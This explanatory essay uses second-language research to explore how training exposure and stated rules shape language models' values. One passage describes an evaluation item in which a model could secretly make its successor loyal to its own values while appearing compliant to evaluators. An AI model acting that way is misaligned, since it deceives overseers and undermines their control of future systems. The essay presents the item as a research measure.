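# Implicit exposure and explicit instruction in how language models acquire values

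## How models are trained and what counts as exposure or instruction

A large language model is a neural network that a developer first trains to predict text and then turns into an assistant. During this process, the model comes to favour some answers over others. For example, it will help with one request and refuse another, or tell a user an unwelcome truth instead of flattering them. These preferences come partly from the vast amount of ordinary writing used in the first stage, in which people argue, preach, complain and tell stories about right and wrong. They come partly from a much smaller set of chosen examples, ratings and written principles used later. How the two sources combine, and which prevails when they conflict, are open questions.

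Researchers have studied for decades how exposure and instruction contribute to learning a second language. An adult learning Spanish picks up some of it by hearing it and some from a teacher who states the rules, and researchers still disagree about how much the stated rules contribute to fluent speech. They have also studied how a first language interferes with learning a second, and why some errors never go away. Whether any of this applies to how language models acquire values depends first on what happens in training, and on what "exposure" and "instruction" can mean for a machine.

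### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the network's numerical weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. After hundreds of billions of such steps, the developer has a base model, which will plausibly continue almost any text, whether it is a sermon or a rant.

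Midtraining is a shorter stage that trains on a chosen mix of plain documents, often heavy in mathematics, code and other material the developer cares about. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) distinguishes midtraining from post-training by the training objective, since midtraining keeps next-token prediction and post-training introduces others.

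Post-training covers everything that turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. SFT is closer to pretraining than its name suggests, since the model still predicts the next token of a text that somebody else wrote, though the text is now a good answer to a question. Preference optimization (DPO, after its most common method) works on pairs of answers to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

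Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used an open pipeline to train models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). The pipeline used 500 billion tokens in pretraining, 50 billion in midtraining and about 4 billion in SFT, followed by DPO on 270,000 pairs of answers and no RL. Pretraining therefore used roughly 125 tokens of general web text for every token of SFT.

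Larger projects keep the same order of stages but in different proportions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining, then a stage on long documents, and finally SFT, DPO and RL. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) counts the long-document stage as part of midtraining, which brings midtraining to 150 billion tokens for the smaller Olmo 3 model, and puts post-training at 45 billion. For a second open model, counted the same way, it gives 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion of post-training. Midtraining, counted this way, is about a fortieth of the size of pretraining for the first model and two fifths for the second, while post-training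 stays under one per cent in all three pipelines. These figures measure only quantity, and a small amount of post-training text could easily have a disproportionate effect because it comes last and aims directly at the assistant's behaviour.

### What it means for a model to have values

Here, a value is a model's stable tendency to favour some answers or actions over others, measured by its choices. This definition does not require the model to care about anything.

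The definition assumes that there is something stable to measure, which is not obvious, since the same model often answers the same question differently on a second try. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and treated each model's values as a spread of answers instead of a single point. They found that the answers scatter around a centre that persists across prompts, though simple prompting can shift some values more than others. Part of their evidence comes from an emoji-prediction task, which is only loosely related to values. They also report that about half of 21 representative models varied less in their answers than the people of any nation in a large international survey. This is not very surprising, because one model answering many times is more like one person than a country. Still, the results fit the modest assumption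 that a model's choices cluster around a stable centre.

Researchers usually test models with forced-choice questions. Tice and colleagues used 4,174 of them, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor adopt the goals the developers specified, even though the model's own preferences may then disappear from future systems. Or it can make the successor loyal to the model's own values while appearing to evaluators to follow the official specification. The researchers count the second choice as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. They put each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders, because models are sensitive to wording and to which option comes first. The score is the share of misaligned choices.

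Such a score measures which option a model picks in a written question, and the model might behave differently with real tools and a long task. The format also creates some of the preferences it records. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" when comparing two values in the abstract. Depending on the model, between 48 and 100 per cent of answers were one of these two. A question that allows only A or B makes these answers look like firm preferences, so a difference between two models on the same questions is better evidence than the absolute score of either.

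### Awareness, and a substitute for it

Second language researchers define "explicit" and "implicit" by the learner's awareness. Explicit knowledge is conscious and can be put into words, such as the rule that an English verb takes an -s after "she". Implicit knowledge is intuitive, and speakers use it quickly and automatically but cannot state it. In explicit learning, a person deliberately tries to master something, perhaps by guessing at a pattern and testing the guess, and a single encounter can be enough. In implicit learning, a person picks up a regularity from examples without noticing, which is slow and takes a lot of input.

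None of this transfers directly to models, because there is no agreed way to detect awareness in a model. With people, researchers ask learners to describe any rule they noticed, to rate their confidence, or to say whether an answer came from a guess, an intuition, a memory or a rule. These reports do not always agree with behavioural measures such as reaction times. A model's reports have a more basic problem, because training shapes them just as it shapes the rest of the model's output. A model trained on thousands of grammar books can write "I applied the rule" whether or not anything like the rule contributed to its answer.

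The mechanics of training don't separate exposure from instruction either. A student can decide to study, but pretraining adjusts the same weights by the same procedure whether the text is a rule or an anecdote. Models that write out their reasoning before answering are closer to the human case, since they can state a rule and then apply it. But this is a way of using knowledge, which the model could have acquired through either exposure or instruction.

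The word "explicit" can therefore safely describe teaching material, which anyone can read and check for stated rules, but not what goes on in the model. Explicit instruction here means teaching that states a rule or a reason, or directs attention to it. The term does not imply that the model learned explicitly.

Instead of testing for awareness, researchers can compare a model's stated values with its choices. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang et al., 2025) compared the priorities GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave to sixteen values when asked directly with the priorities implied by their choices in concrete dilemmas. Both models ranked privacy fourteenth when asked, but first in their choices. The correlations between stated and chosen rankings were −0.12 and −0.32, which, with only sixteen values, means the rankings were roughly unrelated rather than opposite. Some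 of the gap comes from the method. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions and then excluded them, the correlation for one large model rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

A model's statements can also vary with the wording of the question. Anthropic trained some of its Claude models on documents about its written principles, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The paper also warns that a model may learn to recite such a document without acting on it. The substitute is therefore a comparison between two kinds of test, and the wording of both matters, but anyone can carry it out.

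### Sorting the training material

The distinction between exposure and instruction does not match the distinction between pretraining and post-training. Pretraining text contains many stated rules, in sources ranging from legal codes and etiquette columns to technical papers on how an AI system might deceive its makers. The stages also overlap in midtraining, where Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

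Developers often post-train a model without stating any rule to it. Many have a model spec, a written account of how the model should behave, which Anthropic calls a constitution. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company reorganised its spec in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization. But a developer can have a spec without training the model on its text. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the main audience for OpenAI's spec is human.

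Two widely used methods can train a model without showing it the written rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and their judgments become the training signal. In constitutional AI, a model judges the answers, guided by written principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) points out that both methods use the written rules only to produce labels, so the model in training gets the labels but never the rules. It has to infer the standard from examples, which is more like picking up a language by ear than studying its grammar. It may also infer the wrong standard. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in new situations.

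Training material can state a rule or show behaviour, and either kind can appear at any stage of training. Experimenters have tried every combination, often with synthetic documents, which are machine-written articles, stories or reports made to teach a model something through plain text.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that discuss a model spec and the reasons behind it, before post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reproduced this work on six models and found only weak evidence that such documents change what later fine-tuning teaches. Kutasov and colleagues used fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, also before post-training.

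During post-training, the same group fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 transcripts that it selected only because the assistant in them declined to take an unethical shortcut. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses the rules themselves at this stage. The developers put the relevant part of the safety policy in a model's prompt, collect answers whose reasoning refers to it, and then delete the policy from the prompt. They fine-tune on the remaining prompts and answers so that the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. Finally, they apply RL, using a scoring model that has access to the policy.

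| | Before post-training | During post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule stated** | Documents that explain a model spec, as Li and colleagues used | Training to reason from written safety rules, as OpenAI did |
| **Behaviour shown** | Stories of AIs behaving well, as Kutasov and colleagues used | Demonstration chats in which the assistant passes up an unethical shortcut, also from Kutasov and colleagues |

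The rows are less clearly separated than the columns. The stories often explain why a character acts as it does, so they state reasons as well as show behaviour. Deliberative alignment presents its rules inside example answers, so it also teaches by demonstration. An experiment that compares a story with a rulebook may therefore be comparing different amounts of explanation.

There are three competing views of how this material shapes a model's values. The first is that they are determined by early exposure, because the tendencies a model forms in pretraining persist and later training mostly covers them up. The second is that they are determined by post-training, because pretraining supplies a wide range of possible characters and the later stages select which of them the assistant will be. The third is that they are determined by stated reasons, because the explanations a model has absorbed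 settle what it learns from examples that would fit several different values.

Each of these has a counterpart in second language research, where researchers dispute whether learning stated rules can contribute to fluent use, which they call the interface question. The resemblance can suggest hypotheses about models, but it isn't evidence about them. The human findings are mostly about grammar, in learners who are aware of at least some of what they study, and work that applies these findings to language models also seems limited to grammar. A finding that rules help people notice patterns in what they later hear would suggest an experiment in which two models are given different explanations, trained on identical chats, and then compared by their answers to see whether their values differ.

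## When stated rules help language learners

The logic of comparing two models that received different explanations comes from research on language teaching. A typical study has two groups of learners who do not yet know some piece of grammar, such as the endings of Spanish past-tense verbs. Both groups read or hear sentences that contain it, but only one group gets an explanation, and a test afterwards shows which group learned more. A single study proves little, because the groups are usually small and every researcher teaches and tests differently. Researchers therefore argue mostly from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies.

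### Pooling the experiments

Researchers who pool studies need a common scale for tests that have nothing in common. They use an effect size, which Coe (2002) defines as a way of quantifying the size of the difference between two groups. The best-known version, Cohen's d, is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

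d = (average of the taught group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation

Suppose the comparison group averages 60 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If learners who studied a rule average 71.3, their effect size is 11.3 / 10, or 1.13. If another group studied only well-chosen examples and averages 65.4, its effect size is 0.54. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If scores follow a bell curve, the average learner in the rule group would beat about 87 per cent of the comparison group, and the average learner in the examples group would beat about 71 per cent. With a standard deviation of 20, the same 11.3-mark difference would give an effect size half as large.

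Norris and Ortega (2000), in *Effectiveness of L2 Instruction* ("L2" means a second language), combined results from 49 studies published between 1980 and 1998. They counted a treatment as explicit if it explained a rule or directed learners' attention to one. The average effect size was 1.13 for the 69 explicit treatments and 0.54 for the 29 implicit ones. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show roughly how far chance could have moved each average, run from 0.93 to 1.33 and from 0.26 to 0.82. The intervals don't overlap, so the gap is probably not due to chance.

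The cause of the gap is less clear. A typical explicit treatment combined a rule with focused practice, correction and review, while an implicit treatment often consisted of a single kind of exposure. The explicit groups may have done better partly because they got more teaching.

The underlying studies also have weaknesses. Shin (2010), in *Another Look at Norris and Ortega (2000)*, points out that 23 of the 49 studies did not report assigning learners to groups at random, and that nearly nine in ten samples had 30 people or fewer. Norris and Ortega gave all studies equal weight, although small studies produce more erratic results and journals tend to publish the favorable ones. Shin expects that correcting for this would lower their average effect of 0.96 for all instruction. These weaknesses would probably inflate explicit and implicit effects alike, so they are more reason to doubt the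 size of the effects than the gap between them.

Later meta-analyses also find that teaching grammar works, but they differ on how much the explanation adds. Spada and Tomita's *Interactions Between Type of Instruction and Type of Language Feature* (2010) pooled 41 studies of English grammar and again found larger effects for explicit instruction. Goo, Granena and colleagues' *Implicit and explicit instruction in L2 learning* (2015) used a cleaner design, including only studies that compared both kinds of instruction directly. Explicit instruction was more effective across its 34 studies, but 11 of these came from Norris and Ortega's set, so the two results are not fully independent.

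*Thirty-five years of ISLA on form-focused instruction* (Kang, Sok and Han, 2019) pooled 54 studies of instructed second language acquisition (ISLA), with 5,051 learners. The average effect for all instruction was 1.06, close to Norris and Ortega's, but the difference between explicit and implicit teaching was minor. The effect varied significantly with the type of test, the learners' starting level, the setting and the intensity of the teaching. The evidence that grammar teaching works is therefore much stronger than the evidence that explaining a rule works better than giving a good set of examples.

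It is also unclear whether the effects of explicit or implicit teaching last longer. In the 22 studies where Norris and Ortega could compare an immediate test with a later one, usually given one to four weeks afterwards, the average effect fell from 1.24 to 1.02. It fell less for courses of three hours or more than for those under two hours. But these averages combine explicit and implicit teaching, and there were too few studies to compare how long the effects of each last.

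### Tests that let learners apply a rule at leisure

The main objection to this whole literature is that a learner who has memorised "add -s after he, she or it" can pass a written test without being able to say "she walks" in conversation. About 90 per cent of the measures in the studies Norris and Ortega pooled tested narrow skills, such as choosing the right verb form, filling a gap or judging whether a sentence was grammatical. Only about 10 per cent had learners speak or write freely.

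Results differed widely by type of test. Effects averaged 1.46 where learners picked an answer from a list and 1.20 where they supplied a word or a short phrase, but only 0.55 where they produced language freely. Norris and Ortega checked whether studies had used the more favourable tests more often for explicit treatments, and found a broadly similar mix of tests for explicit and implicit treatments. A similar mix doesn't rule out a bias towards explicit instruction, because the same multiple-choice test may suit someone who has memorised a rule better than someone who has only an intuitive sense of the language.

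The length of the lessons could also bias the comparison toward explicit teaching. About two thirds of the treatments lasted under two hours, which may be long enough to test explicit teaching fairly but far too short for implicit teaching, since implicit learning is so much slower.

Defenders of explicit instruction reply that it also helps in free production. *The interface of explicit and implicit second-language knowledge* (Kim and Godfroid, 2023) collects three figures for this benefit: 0.55 from Norris and Ortega, about 0.75 from Spada and Tomita, and 1.44 from Goo and colleagues. The figures rise over time, but they are not equally good evidence.

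The 0.55 figure is the weakest. In Norris and Ortega's table it covers explicit and implicit treatments together, though Kim and Godfroid present it as an effect of explicit instruction. It comes from only eight studies, and its confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 1.14, so the true effect could be zero. Rod Ellis, in *Implicit and explicit learning, knowledge and instruction*, even finds a slight advantage for implicit instruction on measures of this kind.

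A large effect for explicit instruction doesn't show that the explanation was responsible, since implicit instruction might have had a large effect on the same task. The difference between the two effects is more useful. According to Kim and Godfroid, Goo and colleagues found explicit instruction ahead by 0.45 in free production and by 0.58 in more constrained production. If explicit instruction only helped people work through written exercises, its advantage should have largely disappeared when they spoke or wrote freely, but it shrank by less than a quarter.

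This is a fairly good reply, though it assumes that free production reveals knowledge people use without thinking. Someone retelling a story from pictures can still pause to recall a rule, and researchers disagree about which tests prevent this. The evidence suggests that explaining a rule usually helps on tests that allow time to think, and probably helps in freer use as well.

### The conditions under which rules help

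An average over dozens of studies combines rules that can be stated in one line with rules that native speakers struggle to explain. In *Under what conditions does explicit knowledge of a second language facilitate...*, Hulstijn and de Graaff (1994) proposed nine hypotheses about when explicit instruction helps, to replace the general question of whether it does.

Several of their conditions concern the rule itself. One is complexity, which Spada and Tomita later measured as the number of criteria a learner must apply to reach the correct form. Forming the plural of most English nouns takes one criterion, while choosing between "a", "the" and no article takes several. Two other conditions are scope, which is how many cases a rule covers, and reliability, which is how often it gives the right answer in those cases. "Add -s for the plural" has wide scope and high reliability. A rule that turns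 "child" into "children" covers so few cases that a learner might as well memorise the word.

Redundancy matters because learners can ignore a form when the rest of the sentence already conveys its meaning. In "yesterday she walked", a listener who misses the "-ed" still knows that the walk is over. Whether stated rules help also depends on the type of instruction, the learner, how fluently the learner has to perform, and whether the task is to understand the form or to produce it.

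De Graaff tested two of these ideas. In *The Experanto Experiment* (de Graaff, 1997), two groups of 27 university students took a computer-controlled course in an artificial language, and only one group received explanations. The course taught four structures, which let de Graaff compare simple with complex grammar, and word forms with sentence construction. The students who received explanations did better on the tests, but de Graaff found no evidence that the benefit depended on complexity or the type of structure.

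This was the only study in Norris and Ortega's review to report both random sampling and random assignment, so its main finding deserves more confidence than most. The lack of a difference between structures is weaker evidence, because detecting that a benefit varies takes many more people than detecting the benefit itself, and each group had only 27. Still, Spada and Tomita had far more data and also found that explicit instruction worked better for both simple and complex features. The idea that explanations help only with simple features, or only with complex ones, is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far.

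A rule can also be too vague to use. In *The role of feedback and instruction on the cross-situational learning of vocabulary*, Monaghan, Ruiz and Rebuschat taught 90 English speakers an artificial language with a grammar like that of Japanese. On each trial, participants watched two animated scenes of coloured aliens doing things to each other, heard one sentence, and chose the scene it described. They could not tell what any word meant from a single trial, but over nearly 200 trials they could work out which words went with which aliens, colours and actions.

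About a third of the participants got no help, another third heard a bell after each correct choice, and the rest read a short explanation beforehand saying that the words "tha" and "noo" mark who does something and to whom it happens. The bell group learned faster at first and did better on the vocabulary tests, though hearing the bell during those tests may have helped. The explanation group did no better than the group with no help on either vocabulary or word order. When Monaghan and colleagues tested the two marker words, the explanation group chose the right scene 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

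The explanation was hardly a rule, so this result is weak evidence against explicit instruction. It left out word order and which marker went with which role, so participants still had to work these out from the scenes, like everyone else. The bell conveyed no grammar, but it gave participants feedback on every choice they made. The experiment compares a weak hint at the start with feedback throughout, and a more precise explanation might well have done better.

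### Three accounts of how a rule could reach fluent speech

If explaining a rule to learners improves their spontaneous speech, something must connect the memorised rule to that speech. Researchers call this connection the interface and disagree about it, and Kim and Godfroid review the main positions.

Stephen Krashen holds that there is no interface, meaning that knowledge of studied rules never becomes fluency. In his account, people acquire a language by understanding messages in it, with their attention on the meaning. They use the rules they study only as a monitor, to check and correct a sentence when they have time to think about its form. Studying a rule harder improves only this monitoring.

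Robert DeKeyser defends a strong interface by comparing grammar to other skills. A learner driver begins with instructions such as "clutch, then gear", follows them slowly, and after enough practice changes gear while talking. DeKeyser argues that deliberate practice likewise builds a procedure from a stated grammar rule, and repetition makes the procedure fast. Repeated use of the memory system that holds the rule allows a second system to build up beside it, so a fluent speaker may still be able to recite the rule.

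Nick Ellis (not Rod Ellis) defends a weak interface. In his view, people learn a language mostly by unconsciously keeping a running tally of which forms occur with which meanings, but they can't tally forms they don't register. An unstressed ending is easy to miss, and habits from the first language can lead learners to rely on another cue instead. An explanation gets them to notice the form consciously, and the unconscious tally can then include it.

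These accounts differ most in what has to happen after the explanation. DeKeyser thinks learners have to practise applying the rule, while Ellis thinks they need to meet more language in which they now notice the form. For Krashen, more language helps whether or not anyone explained the rule. In practice these accounts are hard to tell apart, because people who know a rule tend to use it, and using it gives them more examples. Kim and Godfroid note that even researchers who strictly separate explicit and implicit knowledge, such as Jan Hulstijn and Michel Paradis, accept that rules can help in this indirect way. An experiment that finds a benefit from rules therefore counts against only the strictest version of Krashen's position.

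### Putting the accounts to the test

The clearest support for Ellis's mechanism comes from an eye-tracking study of Latin by Myrna Cintrón-Valentín and Ellis (2015), which Kim and Godfroid describe. A Latin sentence can show when something happened through an adverb, such as the word for "yesterday", and through the verb ending. English speakers tend to rely on the adverb. The researchers gave three groups different kinds of instruction that focused on the verb forms. All three looked at the verbs more than an uninstructed group, which looked at them less and less as the study went on. Where people looked during training also correlated with how well they later handled the endings when understanding and producing sentences.

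Sible Andringa and Maja Curcic (2015) found no such benefit when learners had to use a rule in real time. The rule was differential object marking, in which a language marks only some objects of a verb. Spanish, for example, puts "a" before many objects that refer to people. A listener who has absorbed such a rule can use the marker to predict what kind of object is coming and look towards it early. According to Kim and Godfroid, learners who knew the rule moved their eyes much like learners who had never been told it.

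A follow-up in 2019 by Curcic, Andringa and Folkert Kuiken suggests a reason. The rule was about gender, and some learners realised that the small word before a noun could help them predict the correct picture. These learners anticipated more than those who had noticed the gender pattern but not its use for prediction. Learners may know a rule without knowing how it can help them, and a short lesson can easily teach them only the rule.

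Yuichi Suzuki and DeKeyser (2017) looked for the interface in learners' scores on six language tests and three aptitude tests. They fitted two statistical models to the scores, identical except that one included a path from well-practised explicit knowledge to implicit knowledge. The path was positive and statistically significant, as DeKeyser's position would predict. But including it did not meaningfully improve the fit, and scores on the three tests of implicit knowledge correlated only weakly with one another. Learners also took all the tests in one period, so the results couldn't show which kind of knowledge came first.

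Kim and Godfroid therefore followed learners over time. They tested 149 students with English as a second language at an American university early in a semester, and 122 of them again about eleven weeks later. For explicit knowledge, the students judged sentences without a time limit and explained grammatical errors. For implicit knowledge, they judged sentences under time pressure, retold a story and repeated sentences in correct English. The analysis then asked how well each kind of knowledge at the start predicted each kind at the end. Leaving out small terms for the students' daily activities, the result was:

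later implicit knowledge = 0.48 × earlier implicit + 0.33 × earlier explicit

later explicit knowledge = 0.39 × earlier explicit + 0.37 × earlier implicit

If two students began with equal implicit knowledge, but one was a standard deviation ahead in explicit knowledge, the equation predicts that this student would finish a third of a standard deviation ahead in implicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge also appears to influence explicit knowledge about as strongly, so people who use a form well may become better at explaining it.

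This is the most direct evidence of the three for some kind of interface, but it is not very strong. The study was observational, so talent or diligence might have raised both scores. Implicit and explicit knowledge correlated at 0.83 at both time points, which makes their contributions hard to separate. Kim and Godfroid added the path from implicit to explicit knowledge only after seeing signs of it in the data. They also did not check that the tests measured the same abilities at both points.

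The study leaves open the mechanism behind this result. On five days, the students recorded how much time they spent on the form of English and how much on its meaning. If explicit knowledge works by leading people to practise or notice forms, students who spent more time on form should have made more progress. Neither kind of activity predicted a significant gain in either kind of knowledge, though five days of self-reports may be too crude to detect a link.

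On balance, the strict no-interface position looks doubtful, because explicit instruction seems to help even in freer speech and writing. The evidence does not show whether instruction helps through practice, as DeKeyser argues, or through noticing, as Ellis argues.

### Predictions about models

These findings about grammar can suggest predictions about models' values, provided that we specify what result would count against each prediction. Adding a stated rule to the training data also gives the model more text to predict, so the comparison model must get an equal amount of text on the same subject without the rule. Otherwise the experiment would repeat a flaw of the classroom studies, in which the explicit groups often got more teaching.

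Suppose two models train on the same demonstrations of a value, but one first trains on documents that state the value. If stated rules add something to examples, that model should choose in line with the value more often in situations unlike any in the training data. The prediction fails if the two models choose alike. If the model with the rule is better only at answering questions about the rule, the result resembles Krashen's monitor, in that the model can state a principle that doesn't affect its other choices.

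Ellis's account suggests that a rule should help most where examples alone lead the learner to focus on the wrong cue. A model trained on chats in which an assistant refuses to write fake reviews might learn honesty, fear of lawsuits or a dislike of advertising. A document explaining that the assistant refuses out of honesty should therefore make a large difference after these chats, and a small one after chats that already rule out the other readings. It should also work better before the chats than after them, since it is meant to change what the model learns from them. If the document helped equally in every case, that would be evidence against the parallel with noticing. The effect of order is hard to test, because text that comes last in training may have an advantage simply for being recent.

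Suppose two models train on the same cases with the same answers. One repeatedly writes out a rule and applies it to the cases, while the other only reads the rule equally often. DeKeyser's account predicts that the model that practised will follow the rule more reliably when it has to answer immediately, without reasoning. If its advantage disappears when it cannot write out its reasoning, it has learned from practice to consult the rule but not to apply it when answering immediately.

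The alien language suggests that precision also matters. A document that asks a model to balance honesty and kindness, without saying which should prevail when they conflict, resembles the hint about "tha" and "noo". It should have little effect on choices where the two conflict, and a document that settles the conflict should have much more. If both documents have the same effect, the content of the rule matters less than the model having read about the subject.

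Finally, Kim and Godfroid's result in the opposite direction suggests that a model may learn to state a rule that nobody stated to it. If so, a model trained only on demonstrations should describe the value behind them more accurately than it did before. If its choices change but its descriptions become no more accurate, this part of the parallel between language learners and models fails.

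## Interference and fossilization in people and in language models

The learners in these studies already spoke at least one language, which affects what they learn from both rules and examples. A model entering post-training is in a loosely similar position, since it has already formed habits from an enormous amount of text. Research on how a first language affects learning another may therefore suggest when those habits will help or hinder later training, and whether the habits formed at either stage will last.

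### How a first language helps and hinders

Japanese has no articles, so Japanese speakers learning English often say "I went to library". *Dango* (Matta, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence to illustrate transfer, the influence of one language on learning another. Transfer is positive when it helps and negative when it causes errors. Negative transfer is also called interference. German speakers are less likely to make this error because German also requires an article there. But German also has an article in "das Leben ist schön", so transfer can lead them to say "the life is beautiful" in English.

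An error that fits a learner's first language may have another cause. Toddlers learning English as their first language leave out articles too. *SLABERT Talk Pretty One Day* (Yadavalli, Yadavalli and Tobin, 2023) describes a 1974 study in which Heidi Dulay and Marina Burt found that some errors of children learning a second language came from their first, while others resembled those that all children make. To tell these apart, researchers compare learners with different first languages. If Japanese speakers drop far more articles than German speakers at the same level of English, something other than the difficulty of English must explain the gap.

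Claims about models need the same kind of comparison. A post-trained model that flatters its users may have picked up the habit from pretraining, since web text is full of flattery, but the post-training data could be just as responsible. To tell these causes apart, a researcher would have to give the same post-training to models with different pretraining.

### How one cue blocks another

Nick Ellis thinks that rules help people notice forms. He explains why people overlook forms in the first place with blocking, an effect known from experiments on animals. In the late 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise preceded an electric shock, and then presented the noise and a light together before each shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone, although it had predicted the shock as reliably as the noise in the second phase. Rats that skipped the first phase did learn to fear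 the light.

A formula by Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explains blocking by assuming that animals learn only from surprise:

change in a cue's strength = learning rate × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

Suppose an outcome of 1 means that an event is in the past, and a learner already relies completely on the word "yesterday", so its strength is 1. When this learner hears "yesterday she walked", the difference in the brackets is zero, so "-ed" gains no strength, however often the learner hears the sentence. If both cues instead start at zero with a learning rate of 0.2, each gains 0.2 from the first sentence, and both eventually approach 0.5.

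Ellis and Nuria Sagarra (2010) tested for blocking with a few Latin phrases. People who first learned the time adverbs later learned less about the verb endings, and people who first learned the endings later learned less about the adverbs. A second experiment gave people both cues from the beginning. Native speakers of Chinese, which does not mark tense on verbs, learned less about the endings than speakers of Spanish or Russian, which do. The first experiment is stronger evidence for blocking because the researchers controlled what people learned first, while speakers of different languages may differ in other ways.

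Blocking is more likely to apply to networks than most ideas from language teaching, because networks also learn from prediction errors, and Rescorla and Wagner's formula is essentially the same as an early rule for training single-layer networks. The effect may be weaker or absent in large networks, which are more complicated, but an experiment on values could test for it. Suppose that, in a set of training chats, both an alarming keyword and a harmful purpose always predict a refusal. If blocking applies, a model that already refuses because of the keyword should learn little about the purpose, and should go on refusing a novelist who uses the keyword innocently. If it learns as much about the purpose as a model that didn't already refuse because of the keyword, blocking does not apply.

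### Interlanguage and backsliding

Some learner errors don't come from the first language. A learner who hears "do you" at the start of many questions may take it for a single word that marks a question, and then ask "What do you doing?" This error needn't resemble anything in the learner's first language. Larry Selinker, an American linguist, argued in a 1972 paper that learners build a system of their own, which he called an interlanguage. It draws on the first language, the language they are learning, and rules they apply too broadly.

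Selinker also described backsliding, the return of errors that a learner seemed to have overcome. He thought it happened especially when people were anxious or concentrating on a difficult subject, and sometimes when they were very relaxed. According to Selinker, backsliding learners return to their interlanguage, not to their first language.

Researchers call a fine-tuned model's tendency to return towards its pretraining behaviour "elasticity". This would be more like a German speaker lapsing into German than like backsliding in Selinker's sense, which would take the model back to an intermediate state, such as an over-general rule that it learned early in post-training and that later examples corrected. A researcher could tell the two apart by saving copies of the model throughout training and checking which one the final model behaves most like under pressure.

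### Do learners stop for good?

Many adults learning a second language stop improving long before they speak like natives, which Selinker called fossilization. In a well-known case, the linguist Donna Lardiere recorded Patty, a Chinese speaker who had lived in the United States for about ten years. Patty marked the past tense in only about a third of the places that required it, and the rate was about the same nearly nine years later, though she had lived and worked in English all that time.

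In a 2004 book on fossilization, ZhaoHong Han treats this kind of halt as real and lasting, even in motivated learners with plenty of exposure and good teaching. Han applies the idea to particular features, so a learner may get stuck on tense while still improving at word order. Michael Long objected that researchers cannot observe permanence. A learner who has not changed for nine years might change in the tenth, and many studies that reported fossilization were much shorter. Long preferred the term "stabilization", which describes something researchers can measure.

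The evidence favors Long, though the distinction may make little practical difference for someone like Patty. Researchers can make a more precise claim about a language model than about Patty, because they can copy a model that has stopped improving, give each copy a different kind of further training, and report how much training of each kind failed to improve it.

One explanation for fossilization is age. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) reviews theories that the brain becomes less able to change as it matures, for example because it prunes unused connections. Another explanation is entrenchment, the idea that learning itself makes a system rigid. In small artificial networks, units start with middling levels of activity and shift easily, but training pushes them towards extremes,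 where even a large error changes them little. A third explanation is a lack of corrective feedback. If everyone understands "I went to library", the speaker has little reason to change it.

These explanations lead to different predictions about models. If age alone is responsible, a network should not stall, because it has no maturing brain. If entrenchment is responsible, longer pretraining should make later training less effective. If feedback is responsible, reinforcement learning should leave faults in place wherever the scoring model gives the highest score to answers that contain them.

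### Models that learn one language after another

Researchers have tested entrenchment and transfer by training models on one language and then on another. They usually measure the result with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

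Early experiments found transfer but were limited. Oba, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Second Language Acquisition of Neural Language Models*, trained small models on French, German, Russian or Japanese before introducing English. Training on the first language raised English scores by about 5 points for French and German, but by only 1.5 for Japanese and 0.7 for Russian. The final scores ranged from 53 to 61 per cent, so the models had barely learned English grammar.

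Yadavalli and colleagues first trained models on transcripts of adults talking to children in five languages, then on English. English scores were best after German and worst after Indonesian, roughly following the languages' distance from English. But they ran the training only once per language, and the Polish transcripts were about a tenth the size of the German ones. During the English stage, they also froze everything in the network except its representations of individual words, so it couldn't change the grammar it had already learned and would naturally show traces of it.

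Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, used a much better design. They trained models on 15 first languages and introduced English at the beginning, or after a quarter, half or three quarters of training. From then on, the training data contained both languages. They compared each model with one trained only on English, and counted gains and losses separately:

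positive transfer = share of pairs that only the bilingual model gets right

negative transfer = share of pairs that only the English-only model gets right

Overall accuracy can hide both. If each share is 8 per cent, the two models have the same score but disagree on 16 per cent of the pairs.

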